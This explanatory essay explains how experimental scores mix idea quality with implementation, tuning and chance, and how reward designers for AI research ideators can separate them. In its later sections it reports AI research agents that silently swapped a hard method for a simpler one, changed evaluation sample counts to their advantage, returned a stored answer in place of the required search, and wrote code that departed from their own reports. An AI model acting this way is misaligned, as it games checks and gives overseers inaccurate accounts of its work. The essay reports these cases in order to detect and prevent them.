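# Separating the quality of a research idea from the quality of its execution

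## What an experimental result measures

Machine-learning researchers judge most new ideas by experiment. They write a program that implements the idea, train a model with it, test the model, and compare its score with that of an existing method. The score depends on the idea, but also on the program, the effort put into finding good settings for it, and luck. Readers of research papers have always had to take this into account. It now also matters to engineers who use such scores to train language models to propose better research ideas, because the models learn from everything that affected the scores. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *IdeaScientist* that when one system both proposes ideas and carries them out, it is hard to tell whether its success comes from strong ideas or strong execution.

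Suppose two researchers want to improve an image classifier that labels 80.0% of test images correctly. The first proposes giving hard training images more weight, which would raise accuracy to about 82% if programmed correctly. Because of a bug, the program shuffles the images but not their weights, so nearly every weight is applied to the wrong image. The program runs without crashing, the classifier scores 79.1%, and the team drops the idea. The second researcher proposes replacing one activation function (the simple formula that each unit of the network applies to its input) with another. The replacement doesn't improve accuracy, but the researcher spends a week tuning the learning rate and other settings until the score reaches 81.4%, and the team adopts the new function. The old classifier would have reached about 81.5% with the same tuning, but nobody tried it.

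The example is invented, but faulty code does make good methods fail in practice. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026), a guide to doing research with AI agents, describes an agent that ran out of memory while testing a method and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The program was storing a large matrix it did not need. Once the agent replaced that step, the method ran and clearly beat the existing one. The guide now includes the rule "An experiment crash is a bug, not a bad idea." A crash at least gives someone a reason to look for a bug, which the shuffled weights do not.

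### The parts of an experiment

An *idea* is a proposed change or method, stated in words before anyone has written code for it. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for managing ideas in automated research, uses the word in much the same way. Its ideas are short texts with a title, a hypothesis and a plan of experiments, and it keeps them separate from the executable solutions.

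A one-line idea such as "give hard images more weight" does not settle how to measure hardness, how much extra weight to give, or when in training to start. A *specification* is a written statement of the idea that sets out what any program implementing it must do and which choices are left open. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong et al., 2026) writes its specifications as cards that state the required behaviour and list the open choices. An *implementation* is one program that meets a specification. Many implementations can meet the same specification, and they will not all get the same score.

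The *executor* is the person or model that writes and runs the implementation, together with its instructions and budget. For measurement purposes, a language model that may repair its code twice is a different executor from the same model with twenty attempts, because the two will produce different results from the same specification.

Nearly every method has *hyperparameters*, values that someone must set before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. *Tuning* is the search for good values. The *tuning budget* is the number of settings tried, or the compute spent trying them. A *seed* is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run, including the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The same program with another seed usually gives a slightly different score. *Accounting for Variance in Machine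 Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats a benchmark score as one draw of a random variable.

The *baseline* is the existing method or code that researchers compare an idea's result against. In the example, it is the old classifier. A baseline has its own implementation, tuning budget and seed, and problems with any of these can also make the comparison misleading. The new activation function, for instance, won because the baseline was not tuned.

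### How scores train research judgment

*Research judgment* is the ability to tell in advance which ideas are worth testing. It is valuable because testing an idea takes more time and compute than generating one. A language model can write a hundred ideas in the time it takes to set up one experiment, and a single training run may occupy a processor for days.

One way to teach this ability is reinforcement learning, which works as a loop:

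1. The *ideator*, the model under training, reads a problem and the baseline's code and proposes an idea.
2. An executor turns the idea into a program and runs it.
3. The score goes back to the ideator as a reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the ideator so that it proposes more ideas like those that scored well and fewer like those that scored badly.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built such a loop for two tasks, one of which was finding better ways to train a small language model to solve mathematics problems. Their executor includes a language model that edits the baseline's code and a scheduler that finds free processors for the run. The executor receives the text of the idea without the reasoning that led to it. On the mathematics task, the reward is the trained model's accuracy on a validation set, or zero if the run gave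 no valid result. Only the ideator changes during training, so the executor's weaknesses persist throughout and the ideator can learn to work around them. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) divides the work similarly for data-science competitions, with an implementing agent that can call on the trained ideator for help.

Scores can also serve as labels for training or testing a model that predicts which of two experiments will do better before either is run. A developer pairs finished experiments and marks the better one in each pair. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set of 1,000 such pairs from earlier runs of an AI research agent. They judged each candidate program by the highest test score that it or any of its later revisions reached. They acknowledge that this label is biased, because the agent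 preferred to revise programs that scored well early, which gave those programs more chances to reach a high score. The label therefore partly reflects how much further work a program received.

### An additive model of a score

It helps to write the result as a sum. Let *Y* be the score of one experiment minus the score of the baseline. Then

*Y* = *I* + *M* + *T* + *X* + *C*

or, in words: score = idea effect + implementation effect + tuning effect + idea-executor interaction + chance.

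The idea effect, *I*, is how much the idea raises or lowers the score when competent people implement it and tune it no more than they tune the baseline. For weighting hard images, *I* is +2.0 points.

*M* is the amount this particular program adds to or subtracts from the result. It includes the effects of bugs, permitted choices that happened to turn out well or badly, and the executor's general level of skill. If one executor implements every idea, its general level of skill is the same for all of them and cancels out when the ideas are compared.

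*T* is the effect of tuning beyond what the baseline received. The week of trying out settings added 1.5 points to the activation function's score.

The interaction, *X*, is the part of the result that arises only from a particular pairing of idea and executor. For example, one idea might need a hand-written routine for the graphics processor. A specialist's version speeds up training by 10%, while a general coding model's version slows it down by 5%. Both executors would get a 3% speedup from a new rule for lowering the learning rate. The routine is therefore the better idea when the specialist implements both, but the learning-rate rule is better when the coding model does, even if every measurement is accurate. An *idea-executor interaction* is present whenever the ranking of ideas, or the size of the gap between them, depends on who implements them.

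*C* is chance: the seed, and which examples happened to land in the test set.

For the two ideas in the example, the sums look like this, in percentage points:

| | Idea | Implementation | Tuning | Interaction | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hard images | +2.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| New activation function | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | −0.1 | +1.4 |

The team has only the single score in the last column, and no statistical method can separate that score into its five unknown terms. To separate them, somebody has to vary one source while holding the others fixed, for instance by having a second program written from the same specification or by giving the same ideas to a second executor. Zimmer and colleagues likewise let their agents change only one thing per experiment.

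Published models differ in how many of these terms they keep. Choi and colleagues define the value of an idea as the score of its program and assume, for simplicity, that each idea leads to exactly one program. This assumption attributes every term in the sum to the idea. They warn that if the program does not do what the idea says, the score and any lesson from it will be attributed to the wrong idea. Ning and colleagues keep three terms for a given executor: the idea's mean, an effect of the program and an effect of the seed.

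In real experiments, the terms in this sum can depend on each other. For example, if a bug does harm only at high learning rates, *M* and *T* are not independent. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the sources of randomness within a benchmark are not independent either, so adding their separate variances does not give the total variance. The sum is best used as a list of what to control and a first approximation of the sizes involved.

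### Execution noise and execution bias

How much harm the execution terms do depends on whether they go with the kind of idea.

Some effects of execution are unrelated to the idea being tested. A mistyped variable name can spoil a simple program or an intricate one, and a lucky random seed can improve the result of either. This is *execution noise*. It can make the result for a single idea misleading, but it averages out when a learner receives results for many ideas. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and the learner receives results for 100 ideas of one kind, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 3/√100, or 0.3 points. With 10,000 ideas, it is 0.03 points.

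Other effects depend on the kind of idea. Complex ideas need more code and break more often. An idea with three new hyperparameters gives its author more to tune. A method that pays off late in training looks poor if the executor stops every run after half an hour. This is *execution bias*, and more data of the same sort does not remove it. If an executor's mistakes lower the scores of complex ideas by 2 points on average, they still do so after 10,000 results. The learner then predicts, with growing confidence, that complex ideas are worse. That may be true when this executor implements them, but it is a poor guide to what a better executor should try.

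Noise tends to cancel out when results are averaged, but it introduces a bias when only the best result is kept. If a team tests 100 equally good ideas once each and the noise is normally distributed, the top score will overstate its idea's quality by about 2.5 standard deviations. Ning and colleagues note that, of two ideas with the same mean score, the one whose scores vary more has the higher expected maximum. Choosing ideas by the best of several attempts therefore favours those whose implementations are erratic.

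### A good idea rejected, a poor idea accepted

An experiment can mislead a team into rejecting a good idea, as with the weighting of hard images, or accepting a poor one, as with the activation function. If the team can choose only one of two ideas and picks the wrong one, it makes both errors.

For that situation, Ning and colleagues give the probability of a wrong choice under normally distributed noise as Φ(−Δ/*s*), where Δ is the better idea's advantage, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two measured scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the table, the better idea is ahead by 1 point and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows the chance of choosing the worse idea, first with noise alone and then with an added execution bias of 1.5 points against the better idea.

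| Implementations per idea | Noise only | Noise and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 64% |
| 4 | 8% | 76% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 92% |

Repetition nearly eliminates the error when there is only noise, but makes the wrong choice almost certain when the bias is larger than the true gap. Even the left-hand column assumes that each repetition is a *fresh implementation*, a new program written from the same specification without looking at the earlier ones. Rerunning the old program with a new seed redraws *C* but keeps any bug in the code.

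A team that requires a larger margin over the baseline will accept fewer poor ideas but reject more good ones. Wrongful rejections are less likely to be corrected, because a rejected idea usually gets no second test, while an accepted one stays in use and someone may eventually rebuild it and find that the gain has disappeared. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because an ideator that has received low rewards for one kind of idea proposes fewer of that kind, and so produces fewer of the results that could correct the mistake.

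### The tasks of a reward designer

Building a reward for research judgment from experimental results requires the following tasks, roughly in this order.

1. Decide what "quality of the idea" is to mean, and for which executor. This settles whether the interaction *X* counts as part of the quality or as a disturbance.
2. Write specifications, check each program's *fidelity* (the degree to which it does what the specification says), and find out why failed runs failed.
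3. Give every idea, and the baseline, the same tuning effort.
4. Choose how many fresh implementations each idea gets, and how many seeds each implementation gets.
5. When comparing sources of ideas, such as two ideators, assign their ideas to executors at random and keep the rest of the machinery the same. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, does the latter by giving all agents the same code editor and the same system for running experiments.
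6. Turn the results into a reward, which includes deciding what a failed run is worth.
7. Decide how far to rely on cheaper evidence, such as published results or expert opinions of the idea's text.
8. Estimate how much of the execution effect is still in the reward after all this, and limit the claims about the ideator's judgment accordingly.

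## Deciding what "quality of the idea" should mean

The quality of an idea could be defined as the gain that competent people would get from implementing it. This definition doesn't specify who those people are, how many attempts they get, or how to count failed attempts. Researchers can easily settle these questions without noticing. In the software interface of *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a function implements an idea in a copy of the baseline's code, runs the experiment and returns the benchmark result as "a scalar measure of idea quality". That result also depends on the coding model behind the function, and whether it is the right measure depends on the decision it will inform.

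### Three possible definitions

**Expected score.** Ning and colleagues define the quality of an idea *h* on a task *s*, for an executor *e*, as

*Q*ₑ(*s*, *h*) = E[*U*(*s*, *h*, *m*, *r*)]

Here *m* is a program that the executor writes from the specification, *r* is the randomness of the training run, and *U* is the value placed on the outcome. E is the average over the programs the executor might write and the seeds. If the executor wrote a thousand programs for the same idea, each from scratch, *Q*ₑ would be roughly their average value.

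The subscript matters because a different executor might rank the same ideas differently. For example, the executor that Si and colleagues built has a coding model generate ten candidate edits in parallel, and its ranking might change if the model generated only one.

*U* also has to assign a value to failures. In Ning and colleagues' version, a program that runs receives its relative gain over the baseline, minus 0.02 if a reviewing model flags it as having drifted from the specification, or minus 0.10 if the model flags it as not implementing the idea at all. A program that produces no valid score receives −0.10, as if it had made the baseline a tenth less accurate. The designer has to choose these values, and the choice can affect conclusions. Changing the value of a failure from 0 to −0.20 reversed the sign of one small difference between two of Ning and colleagues' rules for choosing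 ideas.

The expected score suits someone choosing which idea to give a particular executor next. It also suits a designer whose ideator will keep working with that executor after training.

An idea's quality can be defined as its **best possible score**, meaning the highest score that any implementation could reach, averaged over random seeds to reduce the effect of luck. The advantage of this definition is that it does not depend on who or what implements the idea. It suits a laboratory head who is choosing a research direction for the next five years and may care little about what today's coding model can do with the idea.

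Nobody can measure an idea's best possible score, because each successful program shows only that the best possible score is at least as high as its own. Defining quality as this score also overrates flexible methods, as *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) shows. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step. With that fraction at zero, momentum is gradient descent, so perfectly tuned momentum can never do worse. Likewise, any idea that adds an optional component to a baseline has a best possible score at least as high as the baseline's, even if the component is useless.

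**Best score within a budget.** A team in a data-science competition submits only its best program, so it wants to know how good that program is likely to be after, say, ten attempts or 100 hours of compute. The maximum favours erratic ideas, but this is not a problem for the team because bad programs do no harm beyond using up some of the budget. With a budget of one attempt, this definition gives the expected score. As the budget grows, it approaches the best score the executor can reach.

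Ning and colleagues distinguish between reusing the winning code after a strong result and implementing its idea again. The best score within a budget is relevant to reuse, provided that someone measures the winning program again on fresh data. The expected score is a better reward for teaching an ideator which ideas are worth implementing again.

### Two coders and two ideas

Suppose a correct program for idea A raises the score by 1 point and a correct program for idea B raises it by 4. A failed attempt leaves the baseline in place, so its gain is zero. A weak coder and a strong coder could each try either idea.

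| | Weak coder succeeds | Weak coder's expected gain | Strong coder succeeds | Strong coder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A (1 point) | 80% | 0.8 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Idea B (4 points) | 10% | 0.4 | 90% | 3.6 |

The weak coder should work on A and the strong coder on B. An ideator that learned from the weak coder's results to prefer A would have learned something true about that coder.

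Applied to the same figures, the other definitions give different answers. By best possible score, B is better, with a gain of 4 points against 1 for A. By best score within a budget, the answer depends on the budget, even for the weak coder. If the coder can attempt one idea twice and keep the best program, its expected gain is 0.96 from A and 0.76 from B. With three attempts, the chance that at least one attempt at B works is 27%, which makes the expected gain from B 1.08, against 0.99 from A. The weak coder should therefore switch to B if it has three attempts.

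The value of a failure matters too. If every failed attempt loses 1 point, perhaps because somebody has to clean up after it, the weak coder's expected gain from B falls from 0.4 to −0.5, while the strong coder's falls only from 3.6 to 3.5.

### When a ranking holds for every executor

The expected score of idea *i* with executor *e* can be written as

*Q*ₑ(*i*) = *I*ᵢ + *S*ₑ + *X*ᵢₑ

where *I* and *X* are the idea effect and the interaction, as before, and *S*ₑ is the executor's general level of skill. If there is no interaction and one executor builds both *i* and *j*, its skill cancels out:

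*Q*ₑ(*i*) − *Q*ₑ(*j*) = *I*ᵢ − *I*ⱼ

If the effects of the idea and the executor simply add, every executor would find the same difference between two ideas. This is the argument for having the same executor, or the same group of executors, build every idea. Doing so isolates the effect of the idea, and it doesn't matter much who the executors are.

The effects of idea and coder are not additive here. The strong coder's advantage is 0.2 points on A and 3.2 points on B. B is 0.4 points worse than A with the weak coder but 2.6 points better with the strong coder. No single value of *I*_B − *I*_A fits both differences, and more data from either coder will not change that.

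If the interaction is milder, the same idea can be better for both coders. Suppose the weak coder succeeded with B 30% of the time. Its expected gain from B would be 1.2, and B would be ahead of A by 0.4 points for the weak coder and 2.6 for the strong one. One could then say that B is better without naming a coder, but the size of its lead would depend on the coder. That is enough to label which of two ideas is better, but a reward proportional to the gain would still depend on the executor.

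When executors rank the ideas differently, no ranking by expected score is independent of the executor. The designer can state quality for one declared executor or for an average over several. An average needs weights, and choosing them amounts to forecasting who will implement the ideas. The weights can decide which idea ranks higher. If each coder writes half the programs, A averages 0.9 and B averages 2.0. If the strong coder writes only one program in ten, A averages 0.82 and B averages 0.72. B averages higher only when the strong coder writes more than about 13% of the programs.

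Ranking ideas by what a correct program gains works in the example only because every correct program for the same idea gains the same amount, 1 point for A and 4 for B, whoever writes it. A real specification allows many correct programs with different scores, and executors differ in which ones they write. A weak coder, for instance, may manage only the simplest version of B. An idea without a declared executor therefore has no unique score. Epidemiologists have much the same difficulty with treatments. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that when a treatment has several versions that nobody has told apart, there is no unique outcome that each person would have under it.

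Studies that divide a quality gap into an idea share and an execution share assume that the effects of ideas and execution add together. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compares economics research by AI systems and by humans, attributes 29% of the gap to execution and the rest to ideas. It treats a near-zero correlation between idea quality and execution quality (0.098) as support for the method. That correlation means that better ideas did not tend to come with better execution, but it does not show whether the two interact, with good execution mattering more for some ideas than for others.

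### How precise the specification should be

Whoever writes the specification partly decides how much of the result depends on the executor. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide to causal analysis in medicine, discusses a parallel case, the treatment "starting breastfeeding". Some mothers who start continue for three months and others stop sooner, some add other food, and some use a bottle. These versions may lead to different infant weights, so the guide recommends defining the treatment more precisely.

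"Give hard training images more weight" has the same problem. One executor might measure hardness by how often the classifier has recently misclassified an image, and cap the weights so that mislabelled images don't dominate training. Another might use the latest error on each image with no cap, which makes training unstable. If the careful version gains 2 points and the careless one loses 1, most of the merit comes from the executor's decisions, and rewarding the ideator for the careful version gives it credit for them.

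Adding detail to the specification reduces this dependence. Suppose it gives the formula for hardness, the cap, the point in training at which weighting starts, and the data structure that keeps each weight attached to its image. Most executors would then write nearly equivalent programs. But the experiment would test only that version, and a poor choice of cap would count against the whole idea. Engineering would also become part of the idea, so ideators would be rewarded partly for knowing how to program.

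*Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a paper on causal inference, offers the workable criterion that versions of a treatment may differ as long as the variation does not meaningfully change the effect. For a specification, this means settling the choices that could change which idea wins and leaving the others open. A designer can check a specification by having two or three executors write programs from it. If their correct programs differ in score by as much as the ideas typically do, an important choice is still open, and the designer should ask the ideator to settle it. The check can miss a choice that all the executors made the same way.

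A specification should leave the programmer some freedom. If it determined the program completely, a second implementation would copy the first and reveal nothing new about the idea. Ning and colleagues have reviewers confirm, before anyone writes code, that each specification is coherent, differs from the baseline and from the other specifications, and leaves meaningful choices to the programmer. They adopted a more controlled format after finding duplicates and internal contradictions among their early free-form specifications.

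All ideas in a comparison also need roughly the same level of detail. An ideator that controls the length of its own text can raise its reward by adding instructions that help a weak executor avoid its usual mistakes, without improving the idea itself. A fixed template with a length limit makes this harder.

### Does tuning belong to the idea?

Researchers omit tuning instructions more often than any other part of a specification, yet these instructions can determine the result. Adam is an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Its formula includes a small constant, ε, that most researchers leave at a default such as 10⁻⁸. With a very large ε, Adam behaves almost like gradient descent with momentum. Choi, Shallue and colleagues describe an earlier comparison that tuned only the learning rate and its schedule and found Adam worse than plain gradient descent on every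 task. When they tuned all of Adam's settings, including ε, it never did worse than gradient descent with or without momentum. They therefore treat Adam with the default ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimizers.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly a training algorithm trains various networks to a target performance on fixed hardware.

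1. Most published training algorithms are templates. Nobody can run one until somebody has chosen its hyperparameters.
2. One choice for all tasks won't do. The team tried 100 settings for each of four algorithms on eight tasks. Whichever single setting an algorithm used throughout, its result on at least one task was at least 16.9% worse than with the best setting for that task.
3. The way of searching for settings changes the result. For an optimizer called AdamW, the team compared a narrow range of settings with a broad range that contained it. With unlimited trials the broad range could not be worse. With 20 trials the narrow range gave better results on every task, for example a median error of 22.0% against 23.6% for one image classifier.
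4. The tuning protocol, including the range to search, must therefore count as part of the method.

Under the benchmark's main rules, each entrant submits an algorithm and a range of settings, and the organisers draw a fixed number of trials from that range. The original rules allowed 20 trials, repeated five times. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which used five trials, also repeated five times. A separate set of rules covers algorithms that tune themselves, and their tuning time counts towards their score.

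This solves the problem for anyone who wants to use a training algorithm. Each entry is a complete procedure that another person can run on a new task, and the competition compares the results that person would get. The winning entry under the main rules trained networks about 28% faster than the baseline on average.

Much of the difficulty remains for anyone who wants to judge the idea inside the entry. Dahl and colleagues found that adaptive optimizers such as AdamW scored better than non-adaptive ones such as momentum, largely because good search ranges were hard to construct for the non-adaptive ones. The scores therefore partly measure how well people have learned to tune each method. Similarly, the competition's best self-tuning entry used a method called Schedule Free AdamW. It would have come eighth under the main rules, well behind another entry that used the same method with tuning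 instructions written for those rules. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that experiments measure specific implementations and cannot directly measure the abstract ideas behind them.

The work of finding a good range is also not counted. Choi, Shallue and colleagues admit that they cannot easily quantify the effort behind their own ranges, which drew on years of experience with particular models. Dahl and colleagues accept that such hidden tuning happens, but argue that it does no harm if the resulting algorithm also works on new tasks. This is a good argument for a benchmark with many varied tasks, but a much weaker one for a reward based on a single task, because hidden tuning may have fitted the method to that task.

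So the argument is useful for a more practical question, but it excludes the idea's own merit by definition. A reward designer can still use it by deciding whether the ideator or the executor supplies the tuning protocol. If the ideator must state the range to search, its choice of range is part of the judgment being tested. If the executor chooses the range, the protocol is part of the declared executor. If the designer doesn't specify who chooses, the ideas the executor happens to know best can get credit for good tuning.

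### Is being easy to implement a merit?

Someone might object that separating ideas from execution discards useful information about how easy an idea is to implement. A method that ordinary programmers get right on the first attempt is more useful than one that only a few specialists can make work, and the ideator should learn that. AlgoPerf deliberately gives easily tuned methods an advantage. On this view, the weak coder's 80% success rate is a fact about idea A and should count in its favour.

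The objection is partly right. Suppose that A has one difficult step and B has ten, and that a coder must get every step right. A coder who gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds with A 80% of the time and with B about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). For a coder who gets each step right 99% of the time, the success rates are 99% and about 90%. These rates nearly match those of the weak and strong coders above. A is easier for every coder who ever makes a mistake, so its simplicity is a property of the idea. But that simplicity outweighs B's larger gain only for coders who get each step right less than about 86% of the time.

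Ease of implementation is therefore a merit that depends on who is executing the idea and what tools they have at the time. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues from the early history of computing that such cases can delay progress.

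Kasimbeg and colleagues found a small example while preparing their competition, for which they needed equivalent programs in two software frameworks, PyTorch and JAX. One speech-recognition network used LSTM layers, an older design for processing sequences. The network ran twice as fast in PyTorch, which had a graphics-processor routine written specifically for these layers. The JAX version became much faster once it had a similar routine. Anyone who had judged LSTM layers by their speed in JAX before then would have underrated the design because nobody had yet written that routine.

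How much ease of execution should count depends on how long the ideator's judgment has to stay useful. If the ideator will work with the current executor for the next few months, the expected score with that executor already gives ease the right weight. If a better executor will replace the current one, the same reward trains the ideator to avoid ideas like B just as they become worth trying.

A designer who is unsure can record the success rate and the gain from successful programs as separate numbers. For B with the weak coder, these are 10% and 4 points. For a new executor, the designer can estimate the success rate from a few trial runs and combine it with the old gain to recalculate the expected score. This works only if the new executor's correct programs score about as well as the old ones. Recording both numbers also takes many attempts for difficult ideas, since at a 10% success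 rate the weak coder needs ten attempts on average to produce one working program.

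## Checking the code against the idea and finding why a run failed

To record an idea's success rate and its gain as separate numbers, someone has to decide which programs were correct. They can't tell from the score alone, because a program that correctly implements a useless idea and a broken program for a good idea may both score the same as the baseline.

Five steps help tell such cases apart. The designer freezes the specification before anyone writes code and asks someone who doesn't know the score to judge whether the code follows it. The designer also runs positive controls (tests whose correct result is already known), classifies each failure, and allows every idea the same amount of repair. Even together, these steps cannot prove that an idea is bad, because of a difficulty that the physicist Pierre Duhem described in 1906.

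### What a failed test refutes

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. The prediction also depends on other assumptions, for example about how the instruments work, and a wrong prediction shows only that something in the bundle is false. The team that weights hard images assumes that the program gives each weight to the right image, that its measure of hardness picks out hard images, that training lasts long enough for the weights to matter, and that the test set can reveal a gain of 2 points. With *H* for the claim that the idea helps and *A*₁ to *A*₄ for these assumptions, the reasoning runs:

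1. If *H*, *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and *A*₄ are all true, accuracy rises.
2. Accuracy does not rise.
3. Therefore at least one of the five is false.

Logic alone cannot say which one, but probability can say a little more. Suppose the team gives the idea a probability *g* of being good and gives the other assumptions a probability *a* of all being true, independently of the idea. Suppose also that a good idea shows a gain only when those assumptions hold, and that a bad idea never shows one. After a failed test, the probability that the idea is good is

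*g*(1 − *a*) / [*g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)]

With *g* at 30% and *a* at 70%, this comes to 11%. If *a* is 95%, it falls to 2%, and the failed test nearly rules the idea out. If *a* is only 30%, it is 23%, and the team has learned very little, which is why it runs the checks to raise *a*.

Evaluators of social programmes faced the same problem in the 1960s. When a job-training course fails to raise employment, the training may be useless, or the trainers may never have taught the course as planned. Edward Suchman, in *Evaluative Research* (1967), and Carol Weiss, in *Evaluation Research* (1972), separated these two explanations. In Weiss's model, a programme starts a process that should produce the desired effect. An implementation failure means the process never starts, while a theory failure means it starts but doesn't produce the effect.

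The middle of this chain can often be measured. When a team weights hard images, the images the classifier gets wrong should count for more in training. The program can log the average weight of the misclassified images and of the correctly classified ones. In the program with the shuffling bug, the two averages would be almost equal, which would expose the bug without anyone checking the accuracy. If the misclassified images do carry more weight and accuracy still doesn't rise, the failure counts against the idea. Some ideas, such as a new activation function, have no obvious intermediate process to measure.

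### Freezing the specification

Before coding starts, the designer stores a dated copy of the specification that nobody can edit. Besides the required behaviour and the open choices, the specification should state the metric, the test data, the smallest experiment that counts as a test, and any intermediate measurement. Ordinary version control is enough for this. Zimmer and colleagues save every experiment as a Git commit and require their agents to write down a goal and a hypothesis for each one.

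A frozen text exposes changes that the executor makes when the work gets difficult. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models carry a machine-learning idea through to a finished paper. One idea combined a world model, a network that learns to predict its environment, with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. The run reached its time limits after 1% of the training steps, and the coding agent decided to rewrite the script around a simpler, standard method. A score from the new script would have measured a different idea. In another attempt, a single error in the baseline led to a series of such simplifications.

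Freezing also protects the test from changes by the agent. One of Zimmer's agents changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation". This happened to improve its results and gave it an unfair advantage over the baseline methods.

A frozen specification can still be wrong. If its measure of hardness mostly picks out mislabelled images, a program that implements it correctly will give those images more weight. An agent may also ignore a written rule. The coding agent that Trehan and Chopra used kept returning to outdated commands and libraries despite instructions in the plan to avoid them.

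If the coder finds that a requirement is impossible or contradictory, the ideator can issue a new version, provided nobody has seen a score yet. If the new version changes the required behaviour, it is a new idea with its own record, and the old idea remains untested.

### Judging fidelity without seeing the score

Someone other than the executor should then check the program against each requirement in the specification and cite the lines of code that satisfy it. This reviewer can grade as coarsely as Ning and colleagues, who used two flags, one for programs that drifted from the idea and one for programs that missed it.

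This judge should not know the score. A judge who sees a disappointing score tends to look harder for bugs than one who sees a good score, so the fidelity label would partly repeat the score. The simplest way to prevent this is to judge the program before the full run, when there is no score. A quick comparison afterwards checks that the code that produced the score is the code the judge read. Without this check, the judge would have approved the tree-search planner and never seen the script that replaced it.

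For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight combinations of language model and agent software each attempt 100 research tasks, then searched the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. In 72.1% of the runs, the code departed from the method described in the agent's own report, which gives an idea of how much a judge might find. The code was compared with a report rather than a frozen specification, and some departures may not have affected the results. But if programs departed from their specifications as often, and every departure hid a gain, *a* in the formula above would be about 28%, and a failed test would provide almost no evidence about the idea.

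In the same study, experts labelled the failures in 50 runs. A model judge that read only the transcript in a single call found 64% of those failures. An agent that could open the code, logs and data, and run programs, found 81%. The agent also worked from a detailed rubric, so the improvement may not all come from its access to the files.

Reading the code is not always enough either. On a task in quantum error correction, Fei and colleagues found a program that contained a real search for the best answer but, by default, skipped it and returned an answer stored in advance. A judge who checked only that the required method was present would have approved the program. Finding the problem requires tracing which lines ran.

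Even a careful reader can also miss small bugs. A line that shuffles the images looks normal in a training script, and it is easy to overlook that no line shuffles the weights in the same order. A short test is more reliable. It gives the program ten images with known weights, shuffles them, and checks that each image still has its own weight. Zimmer and colleagues recommend the same approach for formulas. Comparing a formula with a brute-force calculation on small cases immediately catches an error such as a missing factor of two.

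### Positive controls

The first control is to reproduce the baseline's known score in the set-up that will test the ideas. Research agents don't reliably do this. Trehan and Chopra report that their models went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline's performance was 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

Reproducing the baseline's score shows that the shared code works, but not whether the baseline lacks a useful component. In one of Zimmer's case studies, an agent tried to improve Muon, an optimizer for training language models. The reference code for Muon lacked weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the network's weights slightly at each step. The agent's own idea, a way of rescaling the update, reduced the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by about 3%. Adding weight decay reduced it by about 2%, and the two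 together reduced it by about 5%. Testing them separately showed that the rescaling accounted for only part of the combined gain.

The second control is to reproduce a known improvement. The designer writes a specification for it, gives it to the same executor mixed in with the new ideas, and checks whether the improvement appears. If it doesn't, the training runs may be too short, the test set too small, or the metric insensitive to this kind of change, and the results for every idea tested in that set-up are in doubt.

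The control's known effect should be about as large as the gains the designer hopes to find. Suppose the noise in a measured gain has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the team accepts gains above 1.64 points so that useless ideas pass only 5% of the time. A control worth 3 points will pass 91% of the time, but an idea worth half a point will pass only 13% of the time. The control can therefore succeed even though the test misses most half-point ideas.

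Controls also make coding models look better than they are, because a model has probably seen an established improvement implemented many times. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents consistently fell back on popular methods and libraries. An executor may therefore implement every control well and still make mistakes with new ideas. A control also cannot reveal a bug in one idea's program, such as the shuffled weights.

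### Classifying the failure

With these checks in place, a team can classify a failure by working down a list and stopping at the first line that applies.

| Finding | Where the fault lies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The run gives no valid score | Implementation | Repair the program |
| The program departs from the specification, or the intended process never starts | Implementation | Repair the program |
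| The baseline or the known effect fails to appear, or the experiment doesn't test the claim | Experimental design | Change the test and rerun every idea that used it |
| All checks pass and there is no gain | The idea, as specified | Record a failed test of the idea |

If the repair budget runs out before the checks pass, the cause of the failure is undetermined. Even the last line of the table applies only to this specification, executor and scale.

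Two recent studies classify the failures of research agents by stage. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of 30 published studies of language models and compared the agents' conclusions with the published ones. For each wrong or missing claim, a language model read the complete record of the run, the original paper and the correct conclusions, then named the stage where the error began (planning, implementation, execution or drawing conclusions). The researchers reviewed its answers. For all four agents, most errors began in planning or drawing conclusions.

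One of the original studies tested whether a patient's race changes a model's medical predictions. It removed every sign of race from the clinical notes and then added back a single label, so that only the label differed. The agents instead added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Code that does this can run perfectly and still fail to isolate the label's effect, so the fault is in the design.

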